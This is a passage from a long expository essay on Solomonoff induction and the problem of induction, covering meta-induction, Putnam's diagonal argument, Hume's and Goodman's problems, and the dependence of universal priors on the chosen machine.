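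The regret bound supplies part of what Reichenbach lacked. If the data include the clairvoyant's announced predictions, then "believe the clairvoyant" is a computable predictor. If that predictor takes 200 bits to describe, M loses at most about 200 bits more than a person who believed her from the start. If she keeps her predictions to herself, no reasoner can follow them. The bound also holds at every finite time, whereas Reichenbach's guarantee concerned only the limit.

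### Schurz's meta-induction

Reichenbach's idea was to follow whoever predicts successfully, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed it into a full theory. He distinguishes object-induction, which is ordinary induction about events, from *meta-induction*, which is induction about the success of prediction methods. He first proves mathematically that meta-induction is optimal, then justifies object-induction by its superior track record (Schurz 2024, *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*).

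The proof uses a prediction game. In each round, every method in a finite pool predicts a number between 0 and 1, the true number appears, and each method receives a score. The meta-inductivist can see the other methods' predictions and past scores. The simplest strategy, imitating whichever method has done best so far, can go badly if each method starts to fail as soon as it takes the lead. Schurz's better strategy averages the predictions, weighting each method by the margin by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own and ignoring methods that have done worse. If the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of predictions is never greater than the average of their losses, this strategy's success rate after n rounds is at most √(m/n) below the best in the pool, where m is a constant that depends on the number of methods. If m is 10, the shortfall is at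 most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000.

Like the regret bound, this result assumes nothing about the events. Unlike M, Schurz's strategy is one a person or a computer can follow, because the pool is finite. But the finite pool has drawn objections. Eckhart Arnold questioned in 2010 whether the approach works for infinitely many methods, and Schurz replied that human beings can only consider finitely many. The pool also grows as people invent new methods. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), finds that the argument "comes remarkably close" to justifying induction, but holds that it can justify only sticking with induction for now. In a follow-up with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can cope with a growing pool.

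The step from meta-induction back to ordinary induction is more troublesome. Schurz observes that in many fields some inductive method has been significantly more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has never happened. Meta-induction therefore recommends induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes this transfer of justification from one level to the other. Bakshi accepts the mathematical part but asks how anyone can tell which methods in the pool are inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggest using John Norton's answer, that facts about a particular subject make an induction good or bad. Bakshi replies that Norton's standard conflicts with judging methods by their track records. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's account this was a good inference because of what chemists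 knew about crystals, but it had no superior record of success at the time.

Bakshi also objects that past success cannot single out induction, even when everyone agrees on what induction is. For any inductive method, other methods have made the same predictions so far but will make different ones from tomorrow. Their records are identical, so a meta-inductivist has no reason to prefer one of them. After 1111, the programs for "all ones" and "four ones, then zeros" had identical records in this way. Solomonoff induction separates them by their weights, but the regret bound holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour a break in the pattern tomorrow, so optimality in this sense doesn't justify expecting the past to continue.

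### Putnam's diagonal argument

The regret bound compares the mixture with all computable predictors, on the ground that those are the methods people could use. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 implies that the mixture is not itself such a method. Putnam was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a design for the cleverest possible learning machine. He thought that such a machine should eventually detect any computable pattern, since human scientists can, and that it should be computable, since otherwise it isn't a machine. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

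In its simplest form, the proof starts with any computable predictor p and builds a sequence to defeat it:

1. Calculate the probability that p gives to a 1 as the first symbol. If it is above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
2. Show p the symbols written so far and calculate the probability that p gives to a 1 as the next symbol. Again write 0 if this is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

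p assigns each symbol in the resulting sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol and never converges. The sequence is computable, because p is computable and the steps are mechanical, so some other computable predictor gets every symbol right and loses nothing. The regret of p against that predictor is at least n bits after n symbols, which eventually exceeds any constant.

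For example, after n symbols of which k were ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the procedure writes 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the procedure writes 0, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing this way produces 101010…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct symbol more than an even chance, even though the pattern is obvious. Mixing the rule with a predictor that expects 1 and 0 to alternate would improve it, but the mixture is still computable, so the same procedure will produce a different sequence that the mixture predicts badly.

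Carnap dismissed some of Putnam's patterns, such as a law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. He answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This defence gives up the claim to detect every computable pattern, and with it the kind of universality that Solomonoff sought.

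Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists add hypotheses to a list over time and accept the earliest one that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, following a 1994 analysis by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this depends on where the list comes from. If a program generates the list, it will miss some computable patterns. If the list comes from a source that no program can replace, such as unlimited human creativity, a Bayesian could take hypotheses from the same source. Scientific practice therefore has no advantage over the Bayesian method here.

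### The escape through semi-computability

No program can list exactly the computable sequences, by another diagonal argument. If one could, flipping the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on would give a computable sequence that differs from every sequence on the list. A program that could list exactly the computable measures would lead to the same kind of contradiction, because a mixture over all of them would then be computable, and Putnam's procedure would produce a computable sequence that the mixture fails to predict.

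Solomonoff and Levin avoid this by including more machines in the list. A program can list all monotone machines if the list includes those that get stuck and never print another symbol. The flipping trick then fails because the tenth machine may never print a tenth symbol, which leaves nothing to flip. The machines on this longer list correspond to the semi-computable semi-measures, the class that M belongs to and dominates.

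M is not computable, which Leike and Hutter prove with Putnam's procedure. If M were computable, the procedure would produce a computable sequence whose first n symbols had a probability of at most 2^(−n) under M. But M dominates the measure for that sequence, so this probability must stay above some fixed positive number, which contradicts the 2^(−n) bound for large n.

M detects every computable pattern and is semi-computable, but this is not enough to satisfy even a slightly weaker version of Putnam's requirements. Prediction uses the ratio M(x1)/M(x), the probability that the next symbol is 1 given the past x. As the computer finds more programs, its estimates of M(x1) and M(x) can only rise, but its estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. For example, if the programs found so far contribute 0.04 to M(x), and half of this comes from programs that print 1 next, the provisional prediction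 is 0.5. If the computer then finds programs with a total weight of 0.04 that print x followed by 0, the prediction drops to 0.25. Finding programs with another 0.04 that print x followed by 1 brings it back to 0.5.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that these ratios are not semi-computable. Their proof uses the sequence of repeated pairs. If the ratios were semi-computable, one could build a predictor that uses M's probabilities for the first symbol of each pair and predicts the repeat with certainty. Its measure would be semi-computable, so M would have to give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the new predictor gives it. But on the sequence of repeated pairs, the fraction is the product of M's probabilities for the repeats. Infinitely many of these are below a fixed number less than 1, so the product falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the ratios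 are semi-computable.

Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, close to Putnam's original argument. It again assumes, for contradiction, that the ratios are semi-computable. We can then approximate from below, in parallel, the probability of another 1 after one 1, after two, after three and so on, until one of these values passes 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence of all ones is computable and M converges on it. We write that many ones, followed by a 0. We then look for a further run of ones after which the probability of another 1 is again above 1/2, and write another 0. Continuing forever gives a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which had probability below 1/2 under M. But M converges on every computable sequence, so the ratios are not semi-computable.

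The proof needs approximation from below because a value that has passed 1/2 must not fall back later. M's actual predictions are only *limit computable*, which is a weaker property. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may rise and fall along the way, and nobody knows when they are close.

Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method does not rescue optimality, because M then has stronger rivals. A program can approximate Ω by running all programs in parallel and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped. Each binary digit of the estimate eventually settles, so the digits of Ω are limit computable. A limit-computable predictor can therefore give every digit probability 1, while M loses about one bit per digit. No other limit-computable predictor would be optimal either, because Putnam's procedure works at this level too.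 Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises for still weaker notions of computability.

### Whether an incomputable ideal can guide anyone

Sterkenburg concludes from these results that there can be no universal prediction method. M is optimal among the predictors that come from semi-computable semi-measures, but he sees no independent reason to regard exactly those as the possible methods. He also thinks approximating M doesn't help, because anyone who uses it has to stop the calculation at some point and announce a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's procedure defeats it. Without such a rule, nobody can carry out the method.

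A defender could again appeal to reliability and argue that M converges for every computable source, even if no one can calculate M. Sterkenburg replies that a mixture over just the computable measures also converges for every such source, and yields proper probabilities as well. Levin's construction with semi-measures was worth its complications only because it seemed to bring the ideal closer to something computable.

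The more common defence is that M is a standard to aim at. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Philosophers likewise study ideal norms of rationality that they know no human can meet. Leike and Hutter require such an ideal to be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could even approach it. M's predictions meet this requirement. Limiting each program's length and running time gives a computable version, and raising the limits brings its predictions as close to M's as one likes.

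Sterkenburg doubts that this provides much guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation, so being an approximation doesn't distinguish good methods from bad ones. Every computable version also loses the guarantee of convergence for all computable sources, and in 2023 Sven Neth used this loss to pose a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible.

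He is right that the guarantees for M don't carry over to its approximations. But the regret bound holds for any mixture, including one that a computer can run, so it limits how much a predictor can lose by following that remaining advice. A mixture that gives equal weight to about a million predictors (2^20) has a regret of at most 20 bits against the best of them. Doubling the pool adds only one bit to this limit, but it also doubles the computing time. In practice, computing time runs out long before the regret becomes a problem, so somebody has to decide which predictors to leave out. The definition of M doesn't help with that decision, because it ignores computing time.

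## Whether past regularities must be assumed to continue

The regret bound holds for any positive weights, so it doesn't explain why anyone should assume *persistence*, the premise that regularities in past observations will continue. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience depends on this premise and that nobody can justify it.

### Hume's argument

Hume published his argument in 1739 and again, in a shorter form, in 1748. It has three premises:

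1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the principle that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Logic can't prove this principle. There is no contradiction in supposing that bread will poison people from tomorrow.
3. Experience can't support the principle except in a circle. People have only observed that nature was uniform up to now, and treating this as evidence about tomorrow already relies on the principle.

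If only logic and experience could support the principle, then no argument supports it. Hume didn't recommend giving up induction, though, and he thought people couldn't help using it. Rathmanner and Hutter cite his remark that custom leads people who have always found heat together with flame to expect heat from the next flame.

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that someone who examines only some ravens may miss an exception, and nobody can examine them all. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this only rules out complete certainty in a generalisation. Their reply works against Sextus but not against Hume, whose argument applies equally to the claim that the next raven will *probably* be black.

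Bayes' rule alone doesn't offer a way out of the circle, because the same observation can equally support a regularity that lasts and one that ends. The online post *Justifying Induction* considers the hypothesis that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days. This hypothesis implies a sunrise tomorrow, so seeing one must raise its probability, and the proof of Bayes' rule doesn't assume that nature is uniform. But a commenter points out that the same sunrise equally supports "the sun will rise tomorrow and then never again". If each hypothesis starts at 1% and the sunrise had a probability of 50%, both go up to 2%. The post's author replies that a second sunrise would refute the rival. It would, but the hypothesis of exactly two sunrises would then have gained just as much as the hypothesis of 10,000, and the same problem would arise after a third sunrise with the hypothesis of exactly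 three.

With some priors, Bayes' rule even makes an outcome less likely to recur once it has been observed. Another commenter describes an urn with five white and five red balls. Drawing a white ball and not replacing it lowers the probability of white on the next draw from 5/10 to 4/9.

### Goodman's grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a different problem with the uniformity principle. Let T be a future date. An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before T, or if it is blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If new emeralds resemble the old ones in being green, the first new one examined after T will be green, but if they resemble them in being grue, it will be blue. We therefore can't predict anything from the principle that the future resembles the past until we specify in which respects it does.

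Logic alone doesn't favour "green" over "grue", even though "grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. To show this, Goodman defined a second word, *bleen*, as blue before T and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before T and bleen otherwise", so to them our word would be the one with a date in its definition.

The same problem arises in binary records. Suppose an observer writes 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. Emeralds that stay green produce 1111…, and emeralds that stay grue produce ones until T and zeros afterwards. If the observer instead writes 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, emeralds that stay grue produce the unbroken run of ones. Under either encoding, a method that extrapolates has to favour some patterns over others.

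### Programs that switch

Solomonoff induction has no separate axiom that patterns last. One program prints ones for ever, and for every whole number T, another prints ones until time T and then zeros. As on the toy machine, both programs fit everything observed before T, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then.

The ratio depends on how many extra bits the switching program needs. It has to contain the number T, which takes K(T) bits, along with some fixed instructions. Leaving out a constant factor for the instructions, we get

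weight of "ones for ever" / weight of "ones until T, then zeros" ≈ 2^(K(T))

Hutter gives log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T as an upper limit on K(T), up to a constant, and for most T, K(T) is at least log₂ T. For a typical T near one million, K(T) is between about 20 and 29 bits, so the odds in favour of "ones for ever" are between 1 million and 400 million to one. These odds are the same just before T as before the first observation.

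A run of n ones eliminates every program that would have switched by then, but it can't favour the program that always outputs ones over any program that switches later. A Solomonoff reasoner's confidence that the remaining programs won't switch therefore comes entirely from their prior weights.

Some of this belief doesn't require a preference for short programs. The weights of the infinitely many switching programs must have a finite total. Whatever the weights are, the combined weight of the programs that switch after time n therefore shrinks toward zero as n grows. Commenters on the online dialogue *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* make the similar point that at most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. So anyone who gives "ones for ever" some weight will eventually come to believe it if the ones keep coming.

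However, "eventually" may mean a very long time. A prior could put 90% of its weight on "ones for a billion steps, then zeros". A person with this prior would remain at least 90% sure of the switch to zeros throughout the billion ones, without violating any axiom of probability.

### Laplace's rule and universal laws

After n ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next observation is a 0. It treats the observations as tosses of a bent coin and starts with all possible biases equally probable. Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated a probability of 1/1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day. He added that this answer was correct only for someone who knew nothing else about sunrises. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, many critics ignored this qualification. One of them objected that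 the rule would give a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year, and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance.

The rule gives reasonable answers about the next day but strange ones about long periods. After n ones, the probability that the next k symbols are also ones is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

When k equals n, the probability is about 1/2. Five thousand years of daily sunrises would therefore give only an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another five thousand. As k grows, the probability approaches zero, so no number of sunrises can make it even slightly probable that the sun will always rise.

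Considering only a finite population, as the philosopher Patrick Maher did in 2004, doesn't help much. Rathmanner and Hutter respond with the example of a population of one million ravens. If someone has observed 1,000 of them and all were black, the rule gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%.

This happens because the prior spreads probability evenly over all biases, so each single value gets zero probability, including the bias of exactly 1 that corresponds to "always 1". Bayes' rule can't raise it from zero. People who use Laplace's rule can still become confident of weaker claims. For example, after seeing 1,000 black ravens from an unlimited population, they would be over 99.99% sure that at least 99% of ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter don't accept this as a substitute, because giving every universal law a probability of zero means being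 certain that every such law has exceptions.

One repair is to put half of the prior on a bias of 1 and spread the other half evenly over all biases. The law "always 1" then has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n ones, which is about 99% after 100 black ravens. Under the original prior, its probability would still be zero.

This repair favours one law, and someone might also want to give "exactly half of all ravens are black" a positive probability. M gives a positive weight to every computable law. This is enough for "always 1" to become nearly certain after a long run of ones. The probability M(1ⁿ) of a run of n ones never rises as n grows, and it can't fall below the weight of "ones for ever", so it approaches some value c above zero. After n ones, the probability that the ones never stop is c / M(1ⁿ), which approaches 1. Under Laplace's rule the probability of n ones is 1/(n + 1),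 which falls to zero, so c is zero and the law never gains any probability.

Confirmation is less straightforward if the record also includes things other than ravens. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, prove that observing a black raven sometimes lowers M's probability that all ravens are black. An example by the statistician I. J. Good shows that this can be reasonable. Suppose the world contains a million other birds and either 100 black ravens and no white ones, or 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Picking a bird at random and finding that it is a black raven favours the world with the white raven by about ten to one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the fault lies with Nicod's criterion, the rule that a black raven always supports the law.

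### The probability of a break at the next step

Hutter also derives the probability of a break at each step. After n ones, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to the next symbol being 0, up to factors that depend on the machine but not on n.

To show that the probability is at least this high, he constructs programs that break the pattern. For any program p that prints n ones, a longer program can simulate p until it has printed n ones, then print a 0 and stop. The longer program needs K(n) extra bits to specify n, plus some fixed instructions. Together, the longer programs built from every such p have a total weight of M(1ⁿ) times 2^(−K(n)), reduced by a constant factor. Dividing by M(1ⁿ) gives the lower bound.

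The probability also can't be much higher. The first 0 in a sequence can appear in only one place, so the probabilities that M gives to a first 0 after no ones, one, two and so on add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate these probabilities from below. Any list of probabilities that meets both conditions yields a code for the whole numbers in which more probable numbers have shorter codewords. K(n) exceeds the length of the codeword for n by at most a constant, so the probability of a first 0 after n ones is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)).

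For most n, this is not very different from Laplace's rule. After about a million ones, Laplace's rule gives a 0 a probability of one in a million, while M typically gives it between one in a million and one in 400 million, apart from machine-dependent factors. But small differences matter when we add the probabilities over all n. The terms 1/(n + 2) add up to infinity, so under Laplace's rule a 0 is certain to appear eventually. The terms 2^(−K(n)) have a finite sum, so under M an endless run of ones has a positive probability.

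| Method | Probability of a 0 after n ones | Probability that the ones never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 0 |
| Half the prior on "always 1" | 1/(n + 2)² | (n + 1)/(n + 2) |
| M | about 2^(−K(n)) | approaches 1 |

K(n) doesn't rise steadily with n. For example, 2^20, or 1,048,576, has a short description, made up of an instruction to compute a power of two and about 9 bits for the exponent. Most other numbers of that size need 20 bits or more. M therefore gives a break a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after a typical number of ones nearby. Rathmanner and Hutter compare 1,000,000 ones with 982,093 and stress that a break is extremely improbable after either. Large peaks in the break probability must be rare, since its sum over all n is finite.

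Hutter finds the extra caution less absurd than it looks. People expected software to fail on 1 January 2000 rather than on an arbitrary day, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. He adds that we rarely know exactly how many observations came before, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the peaks. His examples are persuasive for processes that depend on a count, such as a computer's calendar. With ravens, n is only the number that ornithologists have recorded, and the colour of the next raven does not depend on it.

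Some enormous numbers also have short descriptions, and this slows the growth of confidence in a universal law. A tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, equals 2^65536, which has almost 20,000 digits. A program that prints that many ones and then changes is only a few bits longer than one that prints ones for ever, and nobody could collect enough observations to rule it out. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* gives a more extreme example, a short program that prints BB(20) zeros and then ones, where BB(20) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with 20 states can take before stopping. M's probability for a universal law approaches 1 in the limit, but programs like these keep it slightly below 1 for as long as anyone could observe.

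### Laws that change

A law that changes by a computable rule is itself a computable law. If a sequence switches between runs of ones and runs of zeros every thousand steps, a short program describes the schedule, and M's predictions soon reflect it. If the switches are instead random, with a probability of 1/1,000 at each step, the source is a computable measure, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities, although nobody can predict the individual switches.

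Even when the data switch once without any sign in the earlier data, the switch adds only a limited amount to M's loss. If the sequence is ones until T, then zeros, M's loss is about K(T) bits when the first 0 appears. For a typical T near a million, this is about 20 to 29 bits, plus a constant, and the later zeros add little.

Changes that follow no rule add more to M's loss, and the amount depends on how often they happen. Suppose ten switches happen at arbitrary times during a million observations. A program can list the ten times in 200 bits, so M loses at most 200 bits plus a constant over the whole record. Someone who gave each symbol a probability of 1/2 would lose a million bits. But if the switches come every few symbols without any pattern, listing them takes about as many bits as copying the record, and M predicts no better than coin tossing. M can therefore predict well without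 the same law holding at all times, as long as the record has some regularity that a program can exploit.

### Whether this answers Hume

Rathmanner and Hutter hold that Solomonoff induction deals with the uniformity principle without presupposing it. They appeal to Hutter's bound on future errors, whose main term, K(μ | data), is small if the future resembles the past and large if it doesn't. The bound therefore covers both cases, and they say it "does not assume this principle".

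They are right about the theorem, but it doesn't settle Hume's question of what reason an observer has to expect a regularity to continue. After a thousand ones, an observer who doesn't know μ can't tell from the bound whether more ones or an irregular passage will follow, so the bound gives no reason to expect more ones. That expectation comes from the weights, which the observer chose before seeing any data.

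A commenter on *Justifying Induction* tries to give a reason to expect the future to resemble the past. The commenter argues that anyone who expects otherwise must think the present is a special boundary, yet the earlier half of the past looks much like the later half, so there is little sign that moments in time are generally boundaries. The commenter admits that this argument isn't conclusive and concludes that, in a sense, "induction reduces to Occam's razor", the preference for simpler explanations. Solomonoff induction makes this idea exact, because a program that breaks the pattern at time n needs K(n) bits to specify n. This improves on the uniformity principle, which Goodman showed to be empty until someone specifies the respects in which the future should resemble the past. But it resolves Hume's problem only if there is a reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more probable,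 and appealing to their past success would assume induction, which is the circularity Hume identified.

Another commenter on the post tries to do without a preference for simplicity by starting from ignorance and treating all complete descriptions of possible worlds as equally probable. Far more of these descriptions contain a short rule that generates a whole pattern than specify the same pattern piece by piece, which is essentially the padding argument for M. In the worlds with the rule, the pattern continues. The commenter thinks Hume's problem arises only because people imagine building up a world moment by moment.

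Building up worlds moment by moment, with each next symbol equally probable, gives the fair-coin prior, while treating all descriptions as equally probable gives M. Both look like impartial starting points for someone who knows nothing, but only M allows learning from experience. The commenter objects that building worlds piece by piece is a special assumption that needs justification. The choice of a language for the descriptions is also such an assumption, because in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the program for emeralds that stay green could be longer than the one for emeralds that turn blue.

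## What counts as simple depends on the chosen machine

Solomonoff induction predicts that emeralds will stay green only if the programs that describe them as staying green are shorter than the programs that describe them as turning blue. Program length is one of several things people mean by simplicity, and it depends on the universal machine that runs the programs.

### Kinds of simplicity

People usually quote Ockham's razor as advice against assuming more entities than necessary. Scientists also call a theory simple when its equations are elegant or when it has few free parameters, which are numbers they must fit to the data. Program length can rank theories differently from all of these criteria.

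A short program can describe a large number of things. A brief loop prints every whole number up to a million, while a program that prints a thousand of those numbers picked at random typically needs about 11,400 bits. By this standard, a universe with countless stars that all formed under the same laws can be simpler than one with a hundred stars in arbitrary places.

Counting parameters can fail to separate hypotheses that seem very different. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as hours do at 12. The function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which belongs to the family ax + b and maps 0 to 0. But the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has two free parameters, and with a = −6 and b = 9 it fits all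 three observations and maps 0 to 9. Preferring polynomials of low degree would select f(x) = x here, but it does badly with the function that rounds a number down to the nearest ten, even though that function has a short program.

How elegant a theory looks depends on the notation. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that English gives short explanations in terms of minds, Turing machines give short descriptions of grids of cells with discrete rules, and some other language would do the same for continuous mathematics. Maxwell's equations take only a few lines in mathematical notation, but a program that predicts with them must also contain a method for solving them.

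Program length also doesn't measure running time. Another commenter notes that some Turing machines with only six states eventually stop, but after so many steps that ordinary notation can't express the number. A short program can also be hard to understand. It may be impossible to predict what a simple rule for a grid of cells will do without running it. "Someone moved the cup" is easy to understand, but it would need a long program because the program would have to describe a person.

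### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and let the translator t be the compiler with which U imitates V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then t followed by p prints x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(t)

The same argument with the machines swapped gives a limit in the other direction, with a different translator. Together they give the *invariance theorem*:

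|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

where c is the length of the longer translator. The universal priors of the two machines also stay within a constant factor of each other, since dominance makes M_U(x) at least 2^(−length(t)) · M_V(x).

Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. But he thought that the complexities given by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined in practice. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) suggest a larger difference in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*. They compare a translator between machines to an interpreter for a programming language. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on small 8-bit computers, which suggests a constant of 10,000 to 100,000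 bits.

A few hundred bits hardly matter for the complexity of a novel, but they greatly affect prediction because each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. A difference of 300 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10^90. Levin made this point about Kolmogorov's estimate, and thought an acceptable constant would be only tens of bits.

The theorem also depends on choosing the machines before the data. For any two fixed machines, the difference per symbol becomes negligible on a long enough record. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes the data first and then chooses the machines, the difference can be any size. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives the example of a string s of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. He then defines a machine that prints s when its input is 0, and passes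 the rest of the input to the ordinary machine when the first bit is 1. This machine is universal, and it gives s a probability above 1/2.

Any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity by giving more probable strings shorter codewords, such as three bits for a string with probability 1/8. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" seems to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

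### A machine built to favour a switch

Müller's construction also works for predictions. Start with an ordinary universal machine U and a number T, and define a machine V as follows:

- If the first input bit is 0, V prints ones until T and then zeros for ever.
- If the first input bit is 1, V does what U would do with the remaining bits.

V is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for U makes it run on V. Its prior is

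M_V(x) = ½ · M_U(x) + ½ if x is a beginning of "ones until T, then zeros"

M_V(x) = ½ · M_U(x) for every other x

Suppose T is a million, the record is a million ones, and M_U gives this record a probability of 1/1,000. On V, the one-bit program for the switch has a weight of 1/2, and the other programs that fit the record have a total weight of 1/2,000. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. On U, the same record would make a 0 extremely improbable as the next symbol.

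Two machines can make opposite predictions, each with near certainty, even when the translators between them are well under Kolmogorov's few hundred bits long. V needs one bit to imitate U, and U needs a description of V, which consists of some fixed instructions and the 20 to 29 bits that specify a typical T near a million.

The same construction works for any finite record and any continuation. In each case, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints the record followed by the continuation. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more general result by Leike and Hutter, that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over the sequences of a given length.

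If the next symbol is 1 after all, the one-bit program is ruled out. From then on, M_V is exactly half of M_U on the actual record. This factor cancels in every later prediction, so the two machines give the same predictions. V's total loss over the whole record is only one bit more than U's, because V lost less than U during the first million ones.

Someone could build many false switches into a machine, but "ones for ever" would then need a long program. If it takes k bits on the new machine, the machine's prior gives any run of ones a probability of at least 2^(−k), which allows at most k wrong guesses. A machine that predicts a thousand false switches therefore needs at least a thousand bits for "ones for ever".

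### Convergence with more data

The most common reply to machine dependence relies on this limit on mistakes. If the data come from a computable source, every universal prior converges to the true probabilities, so all universal priors converge to one another.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) derives the agreement from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two people start with different priors but agree about which events have probability zero. By the theorem, each should be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they see the same data. Universal priors meet this condition, at least after rescaling into proper measures, because each dominates all the others. Sterkenburg notes that for any two unrescaled universal priors, there are still some sequences on which their predictions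 never converge to each other. But these sequences have a total probability of zero under any computable source.

Convergence guarantees little about any particular prediction. However many green emeralds someone has seen, there is a universal machine on which the method predicts that the next one will probably be blue. Neth grants that agreement in the limit gives the method some objectivity, but thinks it gives no reason to expect green now. The appeal to convergence also assumes that the predictor only observes, whereas an agent that acts on predictions from a badly chosen machine may never collect the data that would correct them.

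### Proposals for a natural machine

Another reply is that V is obviously contrived and sensible people would choose a more natural machine. Levin described one that he thought would keep the constants small, and Chaitin built one around the programming language LISP. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else has made essential use of either. John Tromp's proposal uses combinatory logic, a very sparse language in which a universal program takes 425 bits. But a different machine could be the smallest if program length were measured in another language.

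*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers requiring the chosen machine to have short translators to and from a reference machine, but objects that the reference machine would itself have to be chosen. The requirement is also too weak, because V has short translators to and from U but makes the opposite prediction after a million ones.

Averaging over all universal machines may seem fairer than picking one, but choosing the weights for the average is the same problem as choosing a machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any such average is the universal prior of some machine, provided a program can approximate the weights from below. He also proves that every universal prior is an average of this kind.

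Müller hoped to derive the weights from the machines themselves. The ordinary machine needs a million extra bits to imitate his contrived one, while the contrived machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. He therefore expected unnatural machines to be hard to imitate in general. To measure this, he considered a random walk among machines. After a machine reads one input bit, it behaves from then on like some other machine, so choosing the input bits by coin toss produces a random sequence of machines. If each universal machine turned up with a stable long-run frequency, that frequency could be its weight.

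Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal machines. There is a chain of machines in which each one leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain forever without returning. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but relabelling all the output strings turns any such set into another that works equally well.

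Müller thinks every attempt to remove machine dependence will fail because of this relabelling. One can describe the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the reverse. A string that is simple under one encoding may be complex under another, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either encoding. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding, and they find it easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Even if it is easier, the argument has to come from outside the theory of computation.

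Physics might supply the reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes up Solomonoff's suggestion to use the universe as that machine. The complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper acknowledges some difficulties with this definition. A more basic problem is that people learn by induction which machines are physically possible and how large they must be, so they would already need a prior before they could use physics to choose one.

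Ebtekar and colleagues treat simplicity as relative to the reasoner rather than absolute. They measure program length on a machine with access to everything the reasoner already has, which they call the reasoner's *information vantage point*. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of *Hamlet*" are enough to specify the play, while someone else might need the full text. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can do better than this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

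The one-bit program for a switch at T seems like cheating to us because our language doesn't have T built in. But a reasoner whose language includes T could call our preference for green cheating too. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that experience can't ultimately justify a starting point, because learning which starting points work is itself a learning problem.

### Neth's dilemma

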